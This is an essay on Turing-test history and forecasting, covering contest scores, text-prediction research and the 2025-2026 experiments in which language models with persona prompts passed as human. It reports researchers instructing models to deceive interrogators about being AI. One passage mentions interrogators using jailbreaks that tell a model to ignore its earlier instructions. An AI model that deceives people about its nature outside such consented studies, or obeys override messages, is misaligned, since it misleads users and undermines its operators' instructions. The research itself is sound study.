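| Skill gap | Deception rate, 40% guess | Deception rate, 20% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 21% | 11% |
| 2 | 27% | 20% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 64% | 68% |

With 40% guessing, closing the gap from 6 to 4 raises the score by about one point, while closing it from 2 to 0 raises it by 23 points. A machine that had gone from 6 to 2 would have covered two-thirds of the distance but gained only seven points, six of them between 4 and 2. Someone who extrapolated from that six-point gain would expect the machine to need almost four more gains of the same size to reach 50%, but closing the gap by another 2 would be enough.

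On this curve, a score of 25% corresponds to a gap of about 2.4. A program that started with a gap of 6 would then be 60% of the way to parity, and one that started with a gap of 12 would be 80% of the way. Twelve verdicts were also too few to place Elbot on the curve, because a program with a gap of 6 would fool three or more of 12 judges about 45% of the time, and one with a gap of 2 would do so about 67% of the time.

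The model treats skill as a single quantity and does not predict how fast the gap closes. Programs that relied on stored replies might never have closed it. A low, flat score therefore gave no reason to expect a pass soon after 2008, but the score would also have been low and flat if a pass had been fairly close.

### ELIZA's 23% and Elbot's 25%

The best evidence that the contest score had a floor comes from testing a very old program on modern interrogators. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a three-party experiment in which ELIZA played 133 games against human witnesses. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human in 31 of them, or 23%. The winner of the 2008 contest, held 42 years after Weizenbaum published his paper on ELIZA, scored two percentage points higher.

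GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can discuss almost any subject and ELIZA can discuss none. It scored 21% with minimal instructions, which told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave some background about the game. The more advanced GPT-4.5 scored 36% with minimal instructions. Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between its score and ELIZA's in either of their two groups of interrogators, though the combined groups do suggest one. When they also told GPT-4.5 what kind of person to play, it scored 73%. A score can therefore stay low while a machine's general ability grows enormously, and then double because of better instructions.

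Guessing may not fully explain ELIZA's 23%, since some interrogators may have sincerely taken it for a person. It is also hard to measure how many people guess. A Finnish experiment with a language model, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), let judges answer "undecided". They chose it in 24% of 178 assessments during the games but in only 8% of the 36 final ones. The judges who gave a definite answer at the end were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, so many of them were probably guessing without admitting it. The share of guessers would be smaller against a weaker machine, and the 40% in the illustration could be far off.

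ELIZA and Elbot were also tested in different experiments. Both gave interrogators five minutes and a split screen, but in ELIZA's 2025 test the interrogators knew that exactly one witness was human and had to choose, whereas in Elbot's 2008 test at Reading a judge could call both human. The 2025 interrogators were psychology students and paid online workers, who could have used modern chatbots before, unlike the 2008 judges, who included journalists and philosophers. Elbot was also the best of five programs, and its 12 verdicts are consistent with a true rate of being judged human from about 5% to 57%. For ELIZA, with 133 verdicts, the range is roughly 16% to 31%.

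The rest of the Reading results suggest that the floor there was lower than 20%. The five programs together fooled five to seven judges in 60 conversations, or 8% to 12%, which fits the last column of the table better. Even with a floor of 10%, the score would stay almost flat while the gap was wide.

Scores also depend on who the interrogators are. All six AI witnesses in the 2025 experiment (counting each pairing of a language model with a set of instructions as one witness) scored higher with the online workers than with the students, by 6 to 21 points. Elbot missed the 30% mark by five points, less than the smallest of these differences. Changing the panel could change a contest score more than years of work on a program.

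### Predicting the next letter

Outside the contests, researchers had been measuring a different skill, predicting text, since 1950. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to know how predictable English is. His paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, reached its journal in September of that year, a month before Turing's appeared in *Mind*.

In Shannon's first experiment, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the right letter after each guess. The person got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%, and made most of the mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more letters could plausibly come next. In a later experiment, the subject knew the previous 100 letters and kept guessing the next one until correct. The first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

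Shannon converted the number of guesses into bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Allowing for the frequency of single letters reduces this to 4.03, and allowing for pairs, to 3.32. With 100 letters of context, Shannon put the figure between 0.6 and 1.3. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the work on a larger scale in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, and point out that Shannon used only one subject.

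An n-gram model makes similar predictions by counting. A trigram model, the usual kind, looks up how often each word has followed the previous two. But most sequences of three words never occur in the training text. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, gives the example of a collection that contains "party on" 20 times but never "party on Tuesday". Plain counting would give "Tuesday" a probability of zero after "party on". Researchers therefore take a little probability from sequences that have occurred and give it to those that haven't.

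Researchers score such models by their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model that considers 100 words equally likely has a perplexity of 100. In general, perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50, the inverses multiply to 1,000, and the cube root gives a perplexity of 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity gives the uncertainty in bits per word, and the pretraining loss that AI companies track today is the same quantity in different units. Perplexities are comparable only when the models are tested on the same text with the same vocabulary.

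### From counting words to learning about them

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM built a trigram model from 583 million words and tested it on a million words of varied American prose. The model needed 1.75 bits per character, while a standard file compression program needed 4.43 (*An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, 1992). The researchers conceded that the trigram idea seemed "almost moronic" as linguistics, since it ignores meaning and most grammar. They proposed their test text as a common standard and called the paper "a gauntlet thrown down" to other researchers.

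Goodman, at Microsoft, combined the best improvements of the following decade. Compared with a standard trigram model, the combination cut perplexity by 50% with 100,000 words of training text and by 41% with 284 million. Longer word sequences stopped helping at five to seven words.

Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal replaced the table of counts with a neural network, a program with many numbers that it adjusts using examples (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, 2003).

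1. Each word in the vocabulary gets its own list of numbers, 30 to 100 of them, which start out random.
2. The network takes the lists for the previous few words and calculates a probability for every word that might come next.
3. The training procedure compares the prediction with the word that actually came next, then adjusts both the network and the lists to make that word more probable.

Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists of numbers. A model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" will therefore give a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room", even if it has never seen that sentence. Unlike a chatbot's stored rule, one sentence of training text improves the model's predictions for many others.

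The best version of the neural model averaged its predictions with those of a trigram model. It had a perplexity of 252 on the text that IBM had proposed as a standard, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. On 14 million words of news reports, the difference was smaller, 109 compared with 117, and training the neural model took about three weeks on 40 processors.

Google instead used simple models and far more text. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Franz and Brants (2006) announced that the company would release word-sequence counts from a trillion words, and wrote that "there's no data like more data". In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained models holding up to 300 billion sequences on up to two trillion words and punctuation marks. The Montreal group's 40 processors would have needed about 8,000 years to train a neural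 network on that much text in the same way.

In 2008, the models with the most data could only count, and the models that generalised from one sentence to another were small. Faster computers later made it possible to train large models of the second kind on large amounts of data. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. It can use any word in a long stretch of preceding text and learns how much weight to give each one. It is hard to say how much of the wait was for hardware, but *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* suggests that some of it was. The paper scaled up the 2003 design on modern machines and found that it did much better than expected, even beating a basic transformer when both had only a short context.

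### Could anyone have seen this in 2008?

Word prediction is easy to pick out now that it has led to a pass on the Turing test. In 2008 it was one of many lines of research, and few people thought of it as a way to pass. But at least one researcher had made the connection in print and proposed prediction as a replacement for the contest score.

Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist in Florida, argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) that answering questions and predicting text seem to require the same knowledge of the world. A witness needs it to say what roses are, and a reader needs it to complete "Roses are". In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) he spelled out the link to the Turing test:

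1. A perfect language model gives every string of text the probability with which people would produce it.
2. A conversation is a string of text.
3. The probability of an answer, given the conversation so far, is the probability of the conversation with that answer added, divided by the probability of the conversation without it.
4. A machine that chooses its answers with those probabilities will answer as people do, so an interrogator cannot tell it from a person.

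The argument is sound for a perfect model, but it doesn't establish how good an imperfect one must be. Mahoney proposed measuring progress by compression, since a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. Compression tests are quick and repeatable and need no judges, whereas he considered contests like the Loebner Prize expensive and dependent on who took part. In 1999 the best program he tested needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, compared with 1.3 at the top of Shannon's range for people.

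Around 2000, in *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, Mahoney plotted the size of more than 30 published language models against their performance. He wrote that the plot suggested the AI problem was "close to being solved" and that a solution would need 10^8 to 10^10 characters of text, in line with Turing's estimate of 10^9 bits. Modern language models have needed far more text.

From 2006 the public could follow such measurements online. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter funded the Hutter Prize, which paid people for compressing the first 100 million characters of a copy of Wikipedia. The record fell from 1.466 bits per character in March 2006 to 1.319 in May 2007. In July, Bowery (2007) announced in *Alexander Ratushnyak Wins Second Hutter Prize Payout* that the next winner would probably reach the range of human performance. A user called Baldrson wrote on the technology site Slashdot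 that text compression was within 1% of "the threshold for artificial intelligence".

The next winner got below 1.3, with 1.278 in May 2009, but no machine passed the Turing test. Extending the trend of 2006 and 2007 would have put the record at one bit before the end of 2009, but it was still 1.225 in November 2017. Compression was therefore also a poor guide to dates, and the dates it suggested were too early.

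The contest score did not measure distance to the goal, partly because nobody had measured how well people could predict the Wikipedia file, as Mahoney acknowledged. Shannon's range came from one person guessing plain letters in a book. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney had earlier noted that a 1996 model scored 1.22 bits per character, and wrote that it was unclear whether the problem was solved. The prize rules also counted the size of the decompression program and limited its memory, so entrants could not benefit from large collections of other text the way Google was.

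The score is also an average over all characters, so an ability that an interrogator would notice at once might barely change it. Much of the early progress comes from spelling and common phrases. Goodman calculated that if a model learned one bit of information about each 20-word sentence, such as whether it was grammatical, its score would improve by only 0.05 bits per word.

Specialists were not confident either. Goodman called the neural approach "a very promising area of research", but a carefully tuned n-gram model had matched the best early neural network on the same data, so the results gave little reason to favour neural networks. In a section of the same report headed "All hope abandon, ye who enter here", he argued that better language models would bring no worthwhile improvement to practical speech recognition, mainly because every improvement took too much memory or computing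 time. That was a fair judgement of the machines of 2001, but cheaper computing could overturn it.

An observer who had followed this work could have known by 2008 that machines were getting measurably better at predicting English, that more text and better models improved them, and that companies were paying for the work because it helped with speech recognition and translation. It was still impossible to know which method would succeed or what perplexity a convincing conversation would require. The progress in prediction did not affect Elbot's score, because Elbot relied on replies that people had written in advance.

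## Later experiments and the first passes

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, the runner-up of 2008, had passed the Turing test. The program still depended on stored replies, and most researchers rejected the claim. In 2025, language models passed a three-party test under much better controls. The argument since then has mostly been about how capable a machine must be to pass that test.

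### Goostman's 29% and 33%

Goostman fooled one of its 12 judges in 2008. It fooled 29% of its judges in 2012, at a contest marking the centenary of Turing's birth, and 10 of 30, or 33%, in five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London in 2014. The University of Reading called the 2014 result a pass because it was above 30%.

Korb made the obvious objection that Turing never set 30% as a pass mark. The score is also imprecise, since 33% of 30 verdicts is consistent with a true deception rate anywhere from about 17% to 53%. That range includes the 2012 score of 29%, which made little news, so the 33% that made headlines was not a measurable improvement. If two of the ten fooled judges had decided differently, the score would have been 27%.

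Critics also disliked the character. A 13-year-old writing in a foreign language made the test easier by lowering what judges expected from a human.

Goostman fooled only a third of the judges, in a small sample. At best, this roughly matched Turing's forecast, fourteen years late.

### Language models in two-party tests

The first large trial of language models was an online game, "Human or Not?", in 2023. According to the summary in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or one of several language models playing invented people, then guessed which it was. They were right in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a machine.

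The machines therefore deceived players 40% of the time. Players must have recognised real people more than 68% of the time, or the overall figure would have been lower. So they could tell people from machines to some extent, even in two minutes, although they made many mistakes.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, came closer. In Jones and Bergen's first experiment with it, interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of conversations when it was given the best-performing set of instructions, and judged real people human in 66%. A second experiment, first circulated in 2024, gave interrogators five minutes with a single witness. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) report in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that GPT-4 passed for human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA.

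That paper's title overstates its result. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human about half the time, but they judged real people to be human significantly more often. In a two-party test, that difference matters more than how close GPT-4's score was to 50%, because it shows that interrogators could still tell GPT-4 from people to some extent. Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4o, a later model, reached 77% in a two-party test when told to play a particular character. That is above the 66% for real people in the first experiment, although comparing scores across experiments is risky.

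### Three-party games in 2025

Jones and Bergen then moved to the harder format. They posted the results in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them in May 2026 with an additional experiment.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and, in a separate replication, 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator wrote first to both witnesses, on a split screen resembling a messaging app, and could stop at any point within five minutes. The machines waited before each reply, longer for longer messages, so that their speed would not give them away. At the end the interrogator had to name one witness as the human, say how confident they were and give a reason.

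The researchers analysed 1,023 games. The conversations were short even for a five-minute limit, with a median of 4.2 minutes and eight messages, about four from each side.

The models that did best had a persona prompt, which told them what kind of person to play. The prompt described an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had chosen it after a preliminary study of five prompts and seven language models. Models with and without the persona also received background information that a human participant would have, such as recent news, the pay for the study or the psychology courses on offer at the time.

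| Machine | Instructions | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The figures are deception rates. ELIZA's 23% served as a floor for comparison, and confirmed that the interrogators could recognise a poor machine.

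### Why 73% is better evidence than 50%

If 50% counts as a pass, a machine can pass because the experiment failed to find a difference. Bored interrogators can produce that score, and a score somewhat below it can look like a match if there were too few games.

For example, the online workers took GPT-4.5 without a persona for the human in 32 of 76 games, or 42%, which is not significantly below 50% and so, read strictly, is a pass. But that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 54%, and the students took the model for the human only 28% of the time with much the same instructions. The problem is milder for LLaMa with the persona. Its 45% among the students, from 108 games, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 55%.

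Neither weakness can explain GPT-4.5's 73%. Guessing pulls a score towards 50%, so careless interrogators would have lowered this score. If a fifth of them were guessing, the others must have chosen GPT-4.5 about 79% of the time. Interrogators chose the model in 185 of 254 games, 58 more than expected if they had all been guessing. A surplus that large would arise by chance less than once in a billion experiments.

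The result is odd because, if interrogators choose the machine as the human 73% of the time, the two witnesses can be told apart. An interrogator who learned to pick whichever seemed less human would be right in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem. If two people played each other, one might win most of the time because of personality or manner, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not a person. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old.

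Their explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like. Some had even picked ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. This explanation is persuasive, and it implies that the 73% could be short-lived. The interrogators received no feedback between rounds, so they could not learn that the casual teenager was usually the machine. People who come to expect slang from chatbots might do much better against the same model with the same prompt.

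### Which questions exposed the machines

Interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about daily life or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning, like the chess and arithmetic questions in Turing's paper.

The most accurate interrogators either said something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few people did either. Jones and Bergen point out that the methods themselves may not explain the accuracy, because the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway. Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least useful approaches. People write constantly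 about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so a language model has plenty of examples to draw on.

Interrogators most often cited a witness's style of writing as the reason for their verdict. They were more often right when they cited how directly a witness handled questions, or when they judged a witness human for not knowing something any AI would get right. Turing expected that a machine would need to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to pass as human, but a modern language model has to withhold correct answers on nearly every subject.

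A Finnish experiment found the same weakness more clearly. *Cultural Competence in Context* sorted 178 verdicts by the kind of evidence the judge relied on. In the 58 that depended on language, such as typing errors or colloquial words, wrong verdicts outnumbered right ones by 35% of the total. When judges relied on their knowledge of language models' habits and limits, right verdicts led by 29%. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, and chose the answer with a missing comma and a word like "gonna" over one that recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. Half of the participants began with language, which misled them more than any other kind of evidence.

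In San Diego, age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots did not consistently predict how accurately people identified the human. The students did somewhat better than the online workers with almost every kind of question, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life and current slang. They still judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real student, to be the human in more than two-thirds of their games with it.

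### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Critics could reasonably say that four questions are too few. In an additional experiment, Jones and Bergen gave 205 online workers 15 minutes and did not let them stop early. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 89 of 150 games, or 59%, and LLaMa in 84 of 151, or 56%. Both passed by the usual standard. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in only 17% of games, so they were paying attention. The evidence that GPT-5 did better than real people is borderline after a correction for testing more than one machine.

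The extra time may have helped interrogators a little. LLaMa had scored 65% with online workers in the five-minute games, nine points more than here with the same persona, though a difference of that size could easily be chance. Comparing GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's 76% can't isolate the effect of the extra time, because the model changed too. But the replication rules out the idea that these models could pass only because the interrogators were in a hurry.

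### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a couple of months before Jones and Bergen posted their first results: one of the most advanced language models could not pass a rigorous test. They argued that no earlier study had followed Turing's instructions faithfully, and they removed the time limit. Interrogators identified the machine, a late 2023 version of GPT-4 called GPT-4 Turbo, in 36 of 37 games.

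GPT-4 Turbo clearly failed Temtsin's test. It succeeded in only one of 37 games, so its true deception rate was very probably below 15%, lower than the rate ELIZA achieved in San Diego. GPT-4 Turbo is surely at least as good at conversation as ELIZA, so Temtsin's interrogators must have tried harder, or had more information, than Jones and Bergen's.

The result is weaker evidence about language models in general. In San Diego, changing only the instructions took GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73%, so one model's failure under one set of instructions doesn't show how another model would do under different ones. Older models also did badly in other three-party tests. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022; later revised and extended) describes live games in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 over one, five, ten or 20 exchanges, and the judges were right every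 time.

The Finnish experiment, in May 2026, is the best check on whether a time limit was helping the machines. Its 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and the machine was ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers registered in advance their prediction that it would fail. They reasoned that models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and that spoken Finnish is very different from written Finnish. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

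The machine passed, with the final verdicts split almost evenly between right and wrong. There were only 36 games, so the true share of wrong verdicts, excluding the three undecided ones, could be anywhere from about 31% to 66%. This is therefore the weaker kind of match, not supported by a score well above 50%.

The games were also less demanding than "no time limit" suggests. Judges had to ask at least three questions, and the median was five. Every participant was answering one person's questions while questioning someone else, which filled much of the time. The software displayed both answers at once, so judges could not use the speed of a reply as a clue, and it prompted the model to write about as many words as the human had. Temtsin's experiment and the Finnish one differed in model, instructions, language and format, and two such small experiments cannot show which difference mattered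 most. They do show that removing the time limit is not enough to expose a machine.

### Does a persona make it a trick?

The most common complaint about the passes of 2025 is that the models needed to be given a persona. Without one, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of interrogators. If slang and short answers make the difference, the passes might seem to depend more on persona details, like Goostman's guinea pig, than on intelligence.

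Jones and Bergen answer that every machine needs instructions from somebody, and that a language model with none would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. Their better argument is that in the three-party format a machine can fail for a superficial reason, such as using the wrong tone, but can't win on tone alone, because it always competes against a real person whose tone is also human.

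This seems mostly right. With the same persona prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 17 points higher than LLaMa, so the prompt alone does not explain its score. Goostman's character gave judges a reason to excuse bad answers, whereas the San Diego persona stopped capable models from sounding like assistants.

Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, distinguishes the ability to appear human from the ability to work out how to do so, and thinks the models had more of the first. The Finnish researchers tested the second ability by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human participants received and asking it to write the prompt for the machine witness. They added the rule about length but otherwise left its prompt unchanged. The machine passed, so a model from 2026 apparently could work out how to appear human, at least well enough to match ordinary judges in a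 small experiment.

Another objection is that the test no longer measures intelligence, if it ever did. Jones and Bergen largely accept this. They suggest that it measures humanlikeness, and that in 1950 a lack of intelligence was the most obvious thing that would make a machine seem unlike a person. On this view, the 2025 result is a real pass, and the dispute is about what passing shows, as it was for Gunderson and Searle decades earlier.

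### Captions, colours and one particular man

Other researchers have changed what the machine must imitate. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) compared people and machines on six tasks. The three language tasks were describing a picture, saying the first word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming colours, listing the objects in an image, and predicting where people would look. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, and 1,916 human judges took part in 72,191 tests.

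They found that machines were getting close to passing for human on both kinds of task. A system's skill at imitation was almost unrelated to its scores on conventional AI tests, which supports the view that the Turing test measures something separate. Simple AI judges were also better than human judges at telling machine answers from human ones. The machines therefore still left traces that people missed, and a machine that passes with human interrogators may still be detectable by other methods.

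Most of these judges read finished answers without asking questions, which is much easier for a machine, as the study's earlier version shows. Judges who read conversations called the machine human 53% of the time and the person human 66% of the time, a modest gap. In the live games with GPT-3.5, where judges chose the questions, the machine fooled nobody. The systems were not all the same in the two settings, but the contrast is large. Colby's 1972 experiments with PARRY had the same limitation, because they used transcripts.

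Wellyanto and colleagues made the task narrower and much harder in November 2026. In their personal imitation game, the machine has to pass for a particular man in front of people who know him. They built a system for the paper's lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024:

1. The author supplied 434,085 messages from ten years of private chats, the results of a personality test, notes on his own writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.
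2. After each new message in the game, the program searched the archive for the 50 passages closest in meaning to the current conversation.
3. It added these to the other material and asked the model for a reply.
4. It then paused and displayed the reply at an ordinary typing speed.

Twenty of the author's friends played without knowing that a machine was involved. A friend questioned two hidden players for up to ten minutes about a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The set topic was meant to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?", which would end the game at once.

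When the machine competed with another friend who was also impersonating the author, interrogators picked the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that neither result differs significantly from chance. The machine may be more convincing than a friend and less convincing than the author, but 30 rounds are too few to establish either. The game is also hard when all the players are human, since interrogators who knew everyone involved were right in only 17 of 30 such rounds.

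The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Those who caught the machine said it overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, repeated the same favourite opening three times, and typed "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation when he usually saved it for the end. It also ignored an insult that he would have answered. Six of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, but only when asked directly.

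### Passed, failed and untried

The answer to whether machines have passed the Turing test depends on the version.

| Version of the test | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 30% mark, five minutes | Goostman narrowly exceeded it in 2014, and GPT-4.5 did so by a wide margin in 2025 |
| Three-party, lay interrogators, five minutes | Passed: GPT-4.5 at 73%, LLaMa at 56% |
| Three-party, lay interrogators, 15 minutes | Passed: GPT-5 at 59%, LLaMa at 56% |
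| Three-party, no time limit | Split: GPT-4 Turbo failed, and ChatGPT 5.2 matched people in 36 games |
| Turing's "as often", scored against men posing as women | GPT-4 Turbo failed, with 1 wrong verdict in 37 against 21 in 37 for the men |
| Imitating a particular person before friends | Undecided: too few rounds |
| Many hours of questions from trained experts | Apparently untried with a current model |

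GPT-4.5 would almost certainly also satisfy Turing's "as often" rule. It fooled interrogators 73% of the time, while the men in Temtsin's games did so 57% of the time. But nobody has shown that it satisfies the rule, because the rule requires the same interrogators for both and these figures come from different ones.

The last row shows the most important gap. Jones and Bergen list the missing experiments: games of an hour or several hours, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. The evidence about questions suggests such interrogators would do better, because the methods that worked best in San Diego were rarely used and easy to teach. The size of the improvement is unknown, and developers could train models to resist the same methods.

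Machines can also be tested on imitating a narrower group of people. In an experiment with rock climbers, cited in the Finnish study, a language model could produce the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Speech is another open area, because a voice offers clues that typing hides. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its test of spoken conversation as preliminary.

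## How dated forecasts of a pass fared

The results of 2014, 2025 and 2026 make it possible to check earlier forecasts of when a program would pass, though the forecasts were rarely about the same test. Huma Shah guessed when a program would reach the 30% mark. Most of the experts surveyed in 2009 had an hour's conversation in mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet on a much longer examination, which nobody seems to have tried yet. He based his date on the growth of computing, and it looks good so far. Kevin Korb also reasoned from a technical trend, the slow improvement of programming, and arrived at 500 years.

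### A bet on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

The two men settled much of what Turing had left open. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules:

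1. A committee with one member for each side, and a third in the middle, picks three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know.
2. Each judge chats by text with the computer and each of the humans for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. All four witnesses may invent their life stories.
3. Each judge says whether each witness is a human or a machine, then ranks the four from least to most human.
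4. The computer passes if at least two judges call it human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the humans.

A session includes at least three trials, but no rule sets how many the computer has to win. With only three judges, a machine with a 30% chance of fooling each one independently would fool two or more in about 22% of trials. The ranking rule would prevent some of these lucky passes, but it could also fail a machine that nobody can tell from a person, because the judges might rank it poorly by chance.

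Kurzweil thought the hardware would arrive first. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 operations a second per connection, which gave 2 × 10^16 operations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach it before 2020. He expected the software to come from copying the brain. Researchers had already modelled about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he believed that brain scanning was improving exponentially. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his later book also assumes that working models follow soon after the scans.

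He didn't expect programmers to specify every connection. He estimated that the human genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, and inferred that most of the brain's complexity must come from experience. He thought a machine would need an education too, and could get much of it by reading books and millions of websites.

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) doubted that reading would be enough for a computer to pass, arguing that people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they know about bodies, perception and emotion. He thought a computer that had read a library would be a kind of idiot savant, and that a smart judge could expose it by asking about the most human parts of life. He also cited the field's record of over-optimism. In the 1980s, investors backed companies selling expert systems, programs meant to match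 human specialists, and many of those companies failed when the programs proved fragile.

Kapor's argument about reading resembles French's, and the San Diego results count against it, because questions about human experience did little to expose the machines. But Kapor was thinking of a judge "bent on exposing" the computer, with hours to do it, whereas the San Diego interrogators mostly made small talk.

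The language models that passed had learned from enormous amounts of text, as Kurzweil expected, but he was mostly wrong about the role of the brain, since their developers had not scanned or reverse-engineered one. If he wins his bet, it will be by a different route from the one he used to defend his date.

Neither man thought that Goostman had settled the matter in 2014. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor the program was and told readers to expect a long period of dubious claims. According to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, he still held to his 2029 forecast in May 2026 and thought it might prove conservative. There had apparently been no official session or settlement by late 2026.

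Other forecasters favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a machine would pass under the bet's rules. By October 2025, 525 users had answered, and they put the chance at 85%. A commenter on a similar question, *AGI When?*, objected that nobody will train a machine to lie as thoroughly as the rules require, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the bet. This seems too strong, since GPT-4.5 needed only a persona prompt to pose as a 19-year-old, though keeping up an invented life for two hours against a judge looking for contradictions would be harder.

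### Twenty-one experts in 2009

Five months after the Reading contest, researchers surveyed 21 people at a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and that 17 were actively doing AI research. The researchers asked when a machine would converse well enough to pass as human. Some respondents asked which version of the test this meant. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the researchers encouraged them to think of an hour-long test, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one by using tricks.

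The table sets the median answers beside the chances that Laplace's rule gives from 58 years of failure.

| Pass by | Experts' median, 2009 | Laplace's rule, from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% | 17% |
| 2040 | 50% | 35% |
| 2075 | 90% | 53% |

A straight line between the experts' first two dates gives about a 20% chance of a pass by 2025, close to the 22% from Laplace's rule. For the period in which machines passed the five-minute test, the experts' forecasts therefore added little to what a forecaster could have calculated from the number of years without a pass. The experts were much more confident about the second half of the century.

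They may also have been an optimistic group, since people who doubt that human-level AI is possible seldom attend conferences about building it. Goertzel and colleagues mention a poll at a 2006 conference of mostly academic AI researchers, in which 41% said computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% said they never would. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than holding a conversation, so the two surveys don't contradict each other, but the choice of respondents probably explains some of the difference.

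It isn't clear whether machines have reached the experts' milestone. The San Diego games were too short, and the longer Finnish ones were few and not very searching. If the Finnish result counts as an hour-long pass, it came 14 years before the experts' median date. But the experts had given a pass by 2026 about a one in five chance, so the result would hardly refute their forecast.

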